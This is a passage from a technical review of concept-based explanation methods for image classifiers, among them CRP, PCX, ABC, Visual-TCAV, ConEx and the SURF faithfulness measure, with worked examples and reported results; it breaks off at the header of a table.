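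Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to the Northern Flicker from the first section, where the heatmap had pointed to the head. The most relevant channel responded to dotted texture, mainly on the bird's body. Channels for red spots and black eyes explained the relevance on the head, and the red-spot channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail feathers. CRP can also trace a channel's relevance to lower channels. For a photo of a bee-eater, the relevance of a channel they named "animal on branch" came from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

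They also tested whether CRP helps people without special training. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants, 25 for each explanation method, judged from the explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases in which it had and 73% of those in which it had not. Grad-CAM, the best of four heatmap methods, reached 75% and 53%. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients, another heatmap method, were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident. Participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear. They knew which artefact to look for, which makes the task easier than searching for an unknown shortcut.

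### Grounding elements chosen by relevance

To illustrate what a channel responds to, researchers usually show the images that activate it most. CRP instead shows the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a class. A channel's activation depends only on the layers below it, while its relevance also depends on how the layers above use that activation, so an image can strongly activate a channel that doesn't contribute to the prediction.

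The difference between activation and relevance is easiest to see in photos with several objects. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, point out that when a photo shows a horse and a rider, the most active channels may respond to the rider and not explain why the model detected a horse. In one such photo, relevance scores for "horse" instead revealed a channel for vertical bars, which responded to the hurdle.

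Achtibat and colleagues also examined a photo of a safe with a watermark across the middle, looking at the channels most relevant in the watermarked area. These channels seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most, but the images in which they were most relevant showed that the network uses them mainly for written characters. They then searched for the classes in which one of these channels, number 361, mattered most. Photos of whistles, mops, screws and can openers carried similar watermarks, which the network used to classify them. The same channel picked up whiskers in photos of pumas and threads in photos of spider webs.

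A person who had seen only the puma photos would probably have named channel 361 "whiskers". Examples chosen by relevance show how the network uses a channel for one class, so a user needs to look at several classes to find out what else the channel responds to. These examples will also be misleading if the relevance scores are wrong, a problem that examples chosen by activation don't have.

A high relevance score also doesn't mean that the network needs the channel. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

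### Buttons that count for and against a laptop

So far each channel has stood for one concept, but several channels may respond to variations of the same thing. To group them, Achtibat and colleagues collect a set of reference images for each channel and compare how two channels respond to both sets. On each image, they calculate the cosine similarity between the two feature maps, which is high when the channels respond at the same places. They average over the first channel's images, then over the second's, and take the mean of the two results:

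similarity(p, q) = ½ × (average over p's images + average over q's images)

Clustering the channels of one layer by this measure produced a group whose reference images showed computer keys, telephone buttons, dials and roofing shingles. Achtibat and colleagues checked how four of these channels contributed to two classes, rather than merging the group into a single "button" concept as a person might.

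| Channel | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | positive | negative |
| 357 | typical keyboard layout | negative | positive |
| 446 | round and angular buttons | none or slightly negative | none or slightly negative |

All four channels responded to the buttons in both photos, partly in the same places. But round buttons raised the score for "remote control" and lowered it for "laptop", while the keyboard layout did the opposite. Channel 446 hardly mattered for either class, though it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

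Merging these channels would have partly cancelled out their positive and negative contributions. The merged "button" concept could then have had a relevance score near zero for both classes, even though the shape of the buttons helps the network tell the classes apart. Similar activations are therefore not enough to establish that channels have the same function, although this one case, with two example photos, doesn't show how often such cancellation occurs.

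### Clustering relevance vectors

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) instead groups by relevance. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), groups whole images rather than patches or channels. For every training image of a class, PCX lists the relevance of each channel in a layer. Two flamingo photos have similar lists if the network classified them for similar reasons.

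PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture model to these relevance vectors. Like k-means, the model finds a chosen number of clusters, but it also estimates how far each cluster spreads in each direction and how likely a new point is to belong to it. In the researchers' tests, it separated classes and detected outliers better than k-means did. Each cluster's centre is a "prototype", which here means a typical pattern of relevance rather than a picture. The training image closest to the prototype is its grounding element.

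Subtracting the prototype from a new prediction's relevance vector shows how that prediction differs from the usual ones. For one flamingo photo, the difference showed that water counted more than usual and the colour red less. The mixture model also gives the photo a likelihood, and a low value indicates that the network reached its answer in an unusual way.

Dreyer and colleagues compared prototypes made from relevance with prototypes made from activations. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, averaged over several layers. Faithfulness measures how much the class score falls when the researchers remove the prototype's most important channels. Coverage is the accuracy of matching new images to one of eight related animal classes. Outlier detection measures how well the method recognises images from other classes, where 50 is chance level. Stability is the similarity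 of prototypes computed from different subsets of the images.

| Measure (higher is better) | Relevance | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Coverage | 66.5 | 41.6 |
| Outlier detection | 78.8 | 60.8 |
| Stability | 90.6 | 98.8 |

The large gain in coverage is probably partly due to how relevance vectors are defined. Each one is specific to a class, so it already includes the effect of that class's weights, which makes classes easier to separate. This objection applies less to the gain in faithfulness, but that gain is small. Activations also give more stable prototypes.

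The prototypes help find faults in the data. The most relevant channel in the prototype for "carton" responded to a grey Chinese watermark over the entire image. Another cluster contained cartons with cats inside, and for these the network used features of the cat to predict "carton". Other prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat". These clusters would be hard to find by reading explanations one photo at a time.

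Dreyer and colleagues also used the likelihood to recognise images unlike anything in the training data. PCX did better than three established methods on networks trained on bird species, but one of them was slightly better on networks trained on ImageNet. PCX can show why it missed an image. For example, a blurred photo passed as a normal "Windsor tie" because many training images of ties had a low resolution and the network had learned to associate blur with the class. PCX needs a fair number of images per class, because its estimates of the clusters' spread are unstable when there are only a few.

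### Feeding the grounding elements back to the model

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) also scores first but still treats a concept as a direction across many channels. The method collects about 500 images that the network assigns to a class and calculates how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributes to the class score. It discards positions with negative contributions and multiplies the activations at the others by their contribution. It then applies NMF to these weighted activations, usually with four concepts. Irrelevant positions hardly influence the factorization, so all the concepts should be relevant to the class, and the method has no separate scoring step at the end.

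The method uses crops from the training images as grounding elements, choosing those whose activations align most closely with a concept's direction. Herdt and Otero Baguer then stack the best-matching crop for each of the four concepts into one image and check whether the network assigns that image to the class. A ResNet50 did so for 99.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The network may already have recognised the class in a single crop, which makes that result less impressive. They therefore repeated the test using only crops that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", it had labelled the four crops jack-o'-lantern, volleyball, volleyball and horizontal bar, but it classified the stacked image as basketball with 96% confidence. This stricter test succeeded for 91.1% of the classes. It also exposed a shortcut, because two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on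 a gym floor, were enough for the network to predict "basketball" with 87% confidence. ACE had also found the jerseys, using a different network.

In the stricter test, the method did slightly better than CRAFT when both used four or more concepts. CRAFT's results got worse with more than six. Herdt and Otero Baguer suggest that CRAFT's concepts cover everything in the images, so the later ones add features that don't help to predict the class. If so, avoiding those features is an advantage of scoring relevance first.

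The test shows that the grounding elements together are sufficient for the class. It doesn't show whether the network uses the same features in ordinary photos, or which part of a crop matters. For example, a crop of a dog's head might represent the whole head, the eyes or the nose. The stricter test also needs a varied set of classes, since photos of aeroplanes are unlikely to supply pieces of a dog.

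The explanation for "Alaskan malamute" failed this test on a ResNet50 trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. The four crops showed mostly dog faces, and the network classified the stacked image as a Siberian husky. Because the explanation did not help tell the two breeds apart, Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a linear classifier to separate activations that support "malamute" from those that support "husky". They then weighted each position by how far it lay on the malamute side of the boundary and applied NMF again. The network classified the new stacked image as a malamute with 81% confidence.

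Three of the four new concepts showed grass. To check this, the researchers pasted a patch of grass into 128 photos that the network had classified as huskies and compared its effect with that of a black patch.

| Average prediction | Original photo | Black patch | Grass patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.100 |

Grass moved the predictions towards "malamute" and the black patch did not, so the network associates grass with that breed. The effect was modest, though, and "husky" still scored higher on average. A reader who saw grass in three out of four concepts might have expected a larger change.

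### One direction to read a concept and another to write it

Herdt and Otero Baguer use the network's class scores to select activations before looking for concepts. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use the network during the search itself. They also give each concept a decoding direction, which measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and an encoding direction, along which the activation moves when the concept gets stronger.

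A small example shows why these can differ. Let the encoding direction of "wheel" be s = (1, 0), and let unrelated variation, such as brightness, lie along d = (1, 1). An activation with 2 units of wheel and 3 of brightness is

2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3)

The dot product with s is 5, which mixes wheel and brightness. The decoding direction w = (1, −1) is perpendicular to the brightness direction and gives the correct amount of wheel, 5 − 3 = 2. But moving the activation along w would also lower the second channel, so it would not add only wheel. This explains why Pahde and colleagues, discussed in the first section, found that a trained classifier is good for reading a concept and the difference of means is good for writing it.

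The method finds decoding directions by clustering, but not by distance as in k-means. Each cluster consists of all the activations on one side of a flat boundary, and an activation can belong to several clusters. The training favours boundaries that put each activation in only a few clusters and leave no cluster almost empty or much too large. The encoding direction then comes from the activations inside a cluster, by measuring how each channel varies with the detector's reading z:

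s = covariance(activation, z) / variance(z)

Doumanoglou and colleagues bring in the network's weights by assuming that the class probabilities should be roughly even when every concept detector is at its decision threshold. During training, they shift the activations to such a point, run the upper part of the network and adjust the directions to make its class probabilities as even as possible. They call this uncertainty region alignment. The assumption is plausible but may not always hold, since a network could give one class a higher probability even when the evidence is ambiguous.

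The two directions give a relevance score for each place in a photo. The class weights multiplied by the encoding direction measure how much the concept affects the class, and the decoding direction measures how much of the concept is present at that place, compared with the undecided state. As in MCD, a residual accounts for what the concepts leave out.

In an artificial dataset with three known concepts, the method recovered both sets of directions. NMF, PCA and k-means could not have done so, because the true encoding directions had negative components and were not perpendicular. For real networks, the researchers altered images to strengthen a detector's response and recorded how the activations moved. In two networks, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. This is good evidence that the two directions of a pair belong together, but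 it doesn't establish that a person would recognise the concept.

### Whether single channels are enough

CRP usually treats every channel as a concept, which works badly if channels mix unrelated things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes single neurons (in a CNN, usually channels) as often interpretable but notes that many respond to several unrelated features. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features than channels stores them along overlapping directions. If that is right, a method has to look for directions, as NMF and sparse autoencoders do.

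In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the CNN used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

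Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If limited capacity caused the mixing, neurons in the smaller versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

The essay also reinterprets the best-known mixed neuron, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). The same report quotes critics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports the single-neuron view for language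 models but doesn't settle the question for image classifiers.

There is evidence for learned directions even in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and found detectors for curves at orientations that the known neurons did not cover. The autoencoders also split some mixed neurons into parts easier to interpret.

Doumanoglou and colleagues made a broader comparison using images with labelled objects, parts and textures. They gave each channel and each learned direction the label that fitted it best. Precision is the share of patches with that label among those the channel or direction picked out. Influence measures how much the class probabilities change when the activation moves along the direction. The table compares single channels with an equal number of learned directions.

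| Network | Precision, single channels | Precision, learned directions | Influence, single channels | Influence, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The learned directions matched the labels better in all five networks, by a wide margin in four. The directions had less influence in three networks, which Doumanoglou and colleagues attribute to clearer concepts affecting fewer classes. The comparison has two weaknesses. A channel that responds to something the collection has no label for gets a low precision, even if a person would recognise the pattern at once. The researchers also fitted the directions to images from the same collection, though without using the labels, which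 may have given the directions an advantage.

None of the five is Cammarata's retrained network, so the results don't refute the essay. But several have newer architectures than the original InceptionV1, and their single channels still did worse than learned directions, so learned directions are the safer choice for a network already in use. A direct test would be to learn directions for the retrained InceptionV1 and see whether they match the labels better than its channels do.

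Even if every channel had one clear meaning, an explanation might still need groups, because a layer can have 2,048 channels and a person can't review them all for each photo. Grouping would then shorten the explanation rather than separate mixed concepts. It would make sense in that case to group channels by relevance, which would keep the round buttons apart from the keyboard when the question is whether a photo shows a laptop.

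## Choosing patches by the network's own feature maps: ABC

A group of channels that respond in the same part of a photo can also show where to cut it. ACE cuts along changes of colour and CRAFT takes crops at random, so neither uses the network's responses to choose patches. One crop may contain half a wheel and some kerb, and another may contain a stretch of wall that hardly affects the class score. Bianchi and colleagues argue that such patches split up things the network recognises as a whole and lead to noisy concepts. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC, 2026), takes patches from the parts of each photo where the feature maps are most active.

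### From feature maps to patches

ABC starts with 500 photos of a class and the last convolutional layer of the network. That layer can have 2,048 feature maps, many of which respond to the same part of a photo, so taking one patch per map would produce many near-copies. ABC therefore groups each photo's maps first. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) developed this grouping in *Interpretable Network Visualizations* to summarise a layer in a few heatmaps. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every map in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread. They rejected k-means because it works best with round clusters, and density-based clustering, the kind SPACE uses, because it removes isolated points that could be important.

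The merging can stop at any number of groups. ABC considers three to eight per photo and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette score, a measure of how well each item fits its group. For one feature map, let a be its average distance to the other maps in its group, and b its average distance to the maps in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the silhouette is 0.75. If the algorithm splits this group in two, the nearest other group is the other half, so b might fall to 1 and a only to 0.8, which gives a silhouette of 0.2. Merging two distinct groups also lowers the score, because it increases a. Because the minimum is three, even a photo with a single object on a plain background yields three patches.

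ABC averages the maps in each group into one "cluster map" and crops one patch per group. It runs SLIC on the cluster map instead of the photo, at three resolutions, and marks the top 5% of values as active. It then selects the segment that captures the most active area with the least inactive area around it, and crops the photo to the rectangle enclosing that segment. The rectangles can have any proportions, and ABC processes them with a version of the network that accepts images of any size, so it avoids the artefacts of filling and stretching.

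ABC may select areas the network doesn't use for its prediction, although Bianchi and colleagues write that it ignores them. In the photo of a horse and rider from the last section, ABC might well crop the rider when the class is "horse". This is because ABC removes only feature maps without any activation, whereas the 2024 procedure removed maps with a zero or negative weight for the class before grouping the rest. ABC finds what the layer responds to, and the relevance score is still needed to establish whether the response matters.

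### Choosing, dropping and merging concepts

ABC averages each patch's feature maps over their positions and applies NMF, as CRAFT does. The 50 patches with the highest coefficients for a concept become its grounding elements. The concept's internal similarity is the average cosine similarity between the activations of these patches. ABC tries between 7 and 20 concepts per class and keeps the number with the highest average internal similarity, a choice that ICE and CRAFT leave to the user.

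Each concept then gets a CAV, which is the mean activation of its 50 patches minus the mean activation of 500 random images. This makes the scores comparable with those of concepts that a user defines by hand. However, the subtraction compares close-up crops with whole photographs, so the CAV may partly represent "close-up". That would be a milder form of the fault that Posada-Moreno and colleagues found in ACE.

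ABC then drops a concept if its internal similarity is below 0.5, and it can merge two concepts if the cosine similarity of their CAVs is above 0.85. For the class "volcano" on the network VGG-16, the first rule removed a concept whose patches had no obvious common theme, and the second merged two concepts that both showed clouds and smoke. Across ten classes and three networks, 4 to 12 concepts per class remained. For "pineapple" on ResNet50, Bianchi and colleagues report that three concepts showing the peel were similar to one another, while two showing leaves were distinct from the peel concepts.

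Merging shortens the explanation but can combine concepts with opposite effects. For example, the CAVs (1, 0) and (0.86, 0.51) have a cosine similarity of 0.86. If a class has weights (1, −2), moving one unit along the first CAV raises the class score by 1, while moving one unit along the second lowers it by 0.16, since 0.86 − 1.02 = −0.16. ABC would still merge them, because the rule doesn't consider the class. This could matter for concepts like the buttons, which counted for "remote control" and against "laptop".

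### What the noise filter can hide

A concept with low internal similarity may be a by-product of the factorization, or it may be something the network uses that takes several forms. The three wheel patches in the MCD example had activations (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Their pairwise cosine similarities are 0, 0.89 and 0.45, which average 0.45, so ABC would drop a concept with these grounding elements. MCD represents the same wheel without loss, using two directions.

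The rule also accepts some concepts that mix different things. Suppose 25 of a concept's patches show wheels, with activation (5, 1), and 25 show sky, with activation (1, 5). A wheel patch and a sky patch have a similarity of only 0.38, but almost half of all pairs show the same thing and have a similarity of 1. The average is 0.69, well above the threshold.

Internal similarity also doesn't measure how much the network needs a concept. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class than to others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that a later study removed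 several units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) still describes selectivity as a poor predictor of importance. These results are only an analogy, because class selectivity is not the same as visual coherence, but they show that a unit can be hard to interpret and still matter.

ABC drops concepts before scoring them, so their relevance is unknown. Grobrügge and colleagues make the same criticism of how ACE excludes outliers. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they set both thresholds by looking at the results. ABC could easily score the dropped concepts too and list them as unnamed. If their scores were low, they could reasonably count as noise. Until someone checks this, we can't assume that the filter makes explanations more accurate as well as easier to read.

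### How Visual-TCAV scores a concept

ABC takes its relevance scores from Visual-TCAV, which combines where a concept appears, how much each part of the layer contributed to the class score, and which channels belong to the concept.

To locate the concept in the photo, De Santis and colleagues average the CAV over positions, which leaves one weight per channel. At each position, they multiply the feature maps by these weights, sum the results and set negative totals to zero. They scale this concept map so that 0 is the typical response to random images and 1 is a strong response typical of the concept's own examples.

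The contributions come from integrated gradients, which avoids the problem of levelled-off responses mentioned in the first section. Suppose the class score rises one-for-one with a channel's activation a until a reaches 1, and then stays constant. At a = 4 the gradient is zero, so the channel seems irrelevant. Integrated gradients raises the activation from 0 to 4 in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. The gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25. Multiplying this by the activation gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, the channel's whole contribution.

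Visual-TCAV computes these values for every channel and position, keeps the positive ones and rescales them. Their total becomes the class's gain in score over an empty layer, divided by the largest gain of any class. The relevance score is

score = Σ over positions [ concept map × Σ over channels (CAV weight × integrated gradient) ]

The CAV weights here are the positive ones, scaled so that the largest is 1. The table works through the concept "wheel" for a photo with two positions and two channels, one for dark rims and one for letter-like strokes. The class "police van" has the largest gain, so the integrated gradients add up to 1.

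| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (rims, strokes) | 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Sum weighted by the wheel CAV (1, 0.25) | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| Concept map for wheel | 1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.425 | 0.025 |

The wheel's score is 0.45. A second concept, "tyre", with nearly the same CAV would score about the same, and a third copy would bring the sum above 1. De Santis and colleagues say that the scores should not be added and that the method can't check whether a set of concepts is complete, so a user of ABC has no residual in which to see what the noise filter removed. Because the method discards negative contributions, it also can't show that a concept counted against a class. However, the scores changed little when De Santis and colleagues added random images to the examples.

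### A volcano classified as a traffic light

VGG-16 classified one photo of a volcano as a traffic light. To find out why, Bianchi and colleagues scored the concepts that ABC had extracted from photos of traffic lights. The grounding elements of the most important concept showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and its concept map marked the electricity cables in the volcano photo. The grounding elements of the second showed cars on a road, and its map marked the bottom of the photo. The cable concept also contributed to "pole", the network's third choice.

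The grounding elements alone would have been confusing, since they show traffic lights and the researchers describe only cables and a road in the photo. The map resolves this by highlighting the cables. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few volcanoes near cities, and that the network has learned to associate cables and roads strongly with traffic lights. This is plausible, but they did not count such photos or paint out the cables to see whether the prediction changed. Because of how the concepts were chosen, the explanation can only include patterns common in photos of traffic lights. If the filter dropped one of those patterns, the explanation would not show its part in the mistake.

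### Matching and removing concepts

Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT in a matching game of 40 questions, 20 per method. Each question showed one patch and three groups of five patches, and participants chose the group that showed the same concept. They got half a point if they chose two groups and one was right. The 216 participants, mostly university students, averaged 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT. Guessing would give about 33%. Knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference.

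The gap is large, but cutting photos by feature maps may not be the reason for it. ABC had dropped its least coherent concepts and merged similar ones, while CRAFT used its default of ten concepts per class, some of which overlapped. Bianchi and colleagues mention this overlap as a possible reason for CRAFT's lower score, since two of the three groups could look almost alike. Running CRAFT with the same two clean-up rules would separate the effect of the clean-up from that of the feature maps.

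They also tested the relevance scores on 5,000 photos, 500 from each of ten classes. Starting with the most relevant concept, they blanked out the pixels where each concept's map was in the top 5% and recorded the class score. The class score fell with both methods, and each further concept made less difference. When they removed each concept on its own, the most relevant caused the biggest drop, and the drop was larger for ABC's top concept than for CRAFT's. They call the two methods comparable in fidelity, so the advantage in the matching game did not come with clearly better scores.

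The test supports the ranking, but it used CRAFT for comparison rather than random regions of the same size. Blanking out part of an object would probably lower the score no matter which explanation was used to choose that part, and the blank areas also introduce artefacts. The test covers only the concepts that remained after filtering.

### A classifier built on a concept graph

In *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026), the concepts are part of the classifier, so filtering them measurably changes its predictions.

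G-CBM is a concept bottleneck model that finds concepts with NMF on the activations of a frozen CNN. Unlike ABC, it cuts photos into overlapping squares of fixed size. For a new photo, it computes a coefficient for how much of each concept every square contains, and sets coefficients below a threshold to zero. Each concept then becomes a node in a graph, represented by the average of the squares' activations, weighted by their coefficients for that concept. A small network passes information between the nodes and then predicts the class.

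ABC derives both a concept's location and part of its score from the same CAV. G-CBM has three separate outputs:

- selection lists the concepts for which at least one square passed the threshold;
- importance measures how strongly the class probability reacts to small changes in a concept's node;
- grounding ranks the squares by their coefficients, each multiplied by the importance of its concept.

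A reader can see when a concept is present but unimportant. But importance is the sum of the absolute values of the gradients, so it has no sign, and a concept that counts against the class can rank first.

Hossain and colleagues compared their ranking with a random order. On a task with two kinds of vehicle from ImageNet, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.71 for their ranking and 0.86 for the random order. The insertion score (higher is better) was 0.94 for their ranking and 0.86 for the random order. The results were similar on three datasets of skin lesions.

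They also trained the model with and without the threshold. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Concepts in use, on average | F1 without filtering | F1 with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 3.8 of 9 | 0.885 | 0.909 |
| PH2 (skin) | 2.0 of 10 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Derm7pt (skin) | 9.0 of 12 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet (two vehicles) | 6.4 of 8 | 0.944 | 0.935 |

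Filtering helped on the skin images and slightly hurt on the vehicles, so weak evidence is sometimes noise and sometimes useful. The differences are small. PH2 has only 200 images, about 30 of them for testing, so its gain is roughly one image. The filter also differs from ABC's, which removes whole concepts rather than weak evidence in individual squares.

### ConEx: from concepts back to a heatmap

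*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) selects patches with other models, whereas ABC uses the network's own feature maps. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and the segmentation model GroundedSAM finds them in the photos. ConEx then computes a CAV from 100 segments that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes, using layer masking to avoid filled backgrounds.

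For a new photo, ConEx makes a concept map much as Visual-TCAV does and multiplies it by relevance from LRP, the method behind CRP. The result is high only where the concept is present and the relevance is positive. ConEx then blanks out each concept's region, measures the relative drop in the class probability and uses that drop as the concept's weight in a combined heatmap. The user can view the combined map or each named concept separately.

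On ResNet50 and ImageNet, the combined map had an insertion score of 59.1 and a deletion score of 8.5, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the best of eight heatmap methods. Part of this small lead may arise because ConEx sets the weights by blanking out regions, much as the deletion test does. In a matching task with 58 people, participants were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD.

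ConEx keeps an attribute only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's photos and it meets a 20% threshold for overlap with the object. The second condition makes it hard for a background feature to become a concept. If a classifier relies on a purple backdrop to recognise apple scab, a correct explanation has to include the backdrop, although Elisha and colleagues count excluding spurious correlations as a strength. ABC could find the backdrop if the feature maps respond to it and the patches are similar enough.

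Elisha and colleagues tested their filter at other settings. Raising both thresholds to 40% left 1,022 concepts, and the scores worsened to 57.4 for insertion and 10.6 for deletion, probably because the filter had removed useful concepts. Lowering them to 5% and 10% left 5,835 concepts, and the scores were worse still, at 56.8 and 11.8. Likewise, repeating ABC's removal test with thresholds above and below 0.5 would help show whether its filter discards concepts that the network uses.

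## Do the relevance scores reproduce the model's output?

Nobody knows how much a concept matters in an ordinary trained network, so researchers have no correct answer to compare a relevance score with. When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they therefore trained networks whose reliance on a concept they could check in another way.

Kim and colleagues took photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They made four training sets and trained one network on each. In one set, the caption always matched the photo. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one in a fixed share of the photos, up to all of them. A network trained on reliable captions could learn to use the caption and ignore the object, so they tested all four networks on photos without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to recognise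 the object.

They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, the object and the caption. The caption examples were captioned photos with every pixel outside the caption shuffled. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the object, even when the captions were always right, and the object had the higher TCAV score in every network. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the object's TCAV score. Heatmaps did much worse. Fifty people who saw heatmaps for two of the networks picked the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

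So the scores tracked the known answer, but the test was easy because the two concepts were very different and appeared in separate parts of the picture. The known answer is also approximate, since a network that had learned both cues could rely on the caption whenever there was one and still do well without it.

### Deleting the top concepts

The usual test for ordinary networks is deletion, where removing the highest-scoring concepts first should make the accuracy or the class score fall steeply. ACE's ranking did well in this kind of test, but its result is hard to compare with those of later methods. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that almost every method came with its own version of the test.

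| Method | What the test removes | Replacement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels | grey | accuracy |
| MCD | pixels | inpainting | accuracy |
| HU-MCD | pixels | none (masking) | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept coefficients | zero | class score |

Kumar and Ahuja have two objections to all of these. One is that the deletion may be incomplete or may remove too much. Black filling barely changes a black tyre, for example. The same problem arises with activations. Suppose "wheel" is the direction (1, 0), "tyre on a road" is (1, 1), and a photo's activation is

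(5, 3) = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)

Setting the wheel coefficient to zero leaves channel values of (3, 3). The first channel, which responds to dark rims, keeps three fifths of its value, so the class score may barely change even if the network depends on wheels.

Their other objection, which also applied to ACE's test, is that the altered input may be unlike the network's training data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that each deletion takes the image further from real data, so the later part of the curve is the least reliable. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack that exploits this weakness, in which researchers hid a model's dependence on features it should not have used by changing its behaviour only on unnatural inputs.

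Deletion also tests only the order of the scores. Three concepts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would get the same result if their scores were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Removing the top concepts is still a common test. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares it with removing the same number of concepts chosen at random from those that also counted towards the prediction, which is stricter than choosing from all concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses a version that can't fail, because it rebuilds the class score as a sum of concept scores and then subtracts the largest ones. The sum has to drop by exactly the amount subtracted, whatever CLIP itself relies on.

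*Why Fake?* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, swaps concepts between images instead of deleting them. It splits an activation into a base and a set of concept coefficients, combines one image's base with another image's coefficients, and checks whether the prediction follows the coefficients. The prediction did so in 87.34% of cases. Swapping keeps each coefficient at a value that an actual image produced, though the combination may be unusual. But with only two classes, "real" and "fake", the prediction would often follow the coefficients by chance, and swapping all the coefficients at once doesn't test the score of any single concept.

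### SURF: rebuilding every class score

Kumar and Ahuja leave the image alone. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, it should be possible to calculate the network's output from it. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), does this with a weighted sum:

rebuilt score of a class = bias + Σ (relevance score of concept × amount of concept in the image)

They chose such a simple formula because it resembles how a reader connects an explanation to a prediction. ConceptSHAP's completeness measure uses an extra network that the reader never sees for this step.

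The last layer of a classifier already has this form. If a class has weights w and the activation is a, the class score without the bias is

a · w = |w| × (a · w/|w|)

An explanation with one concept per class, with direction w/|w| and relevance score |w|, therefore reproduces the network exactly. It would be useless to a reader, but SURF can start from it as a perfect case.

SURF compares the rebuilt scores with the network's own for all classes, not just the predicted one. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the scores. The probability error first converts both sets of scores to probabilities, then adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. For example, let the network give three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let the explanation give them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

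(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

An error of 0 means the two lists of probabilities are identical, and an error of 1 means they don't overlap. Both lists rank the same class first, but a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes.

### A check with random scores

A measure of faithfulness should give worse results when the explanation gets worse. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a photo dataset with 101 classes in their version. They started with the perfect explanation, replaced its relevance scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, and then made the directions random too. The table gives the probability errors under SURF and the measures that came with ICE and ConceptSHAP.

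| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random scores | Random scores and directions |
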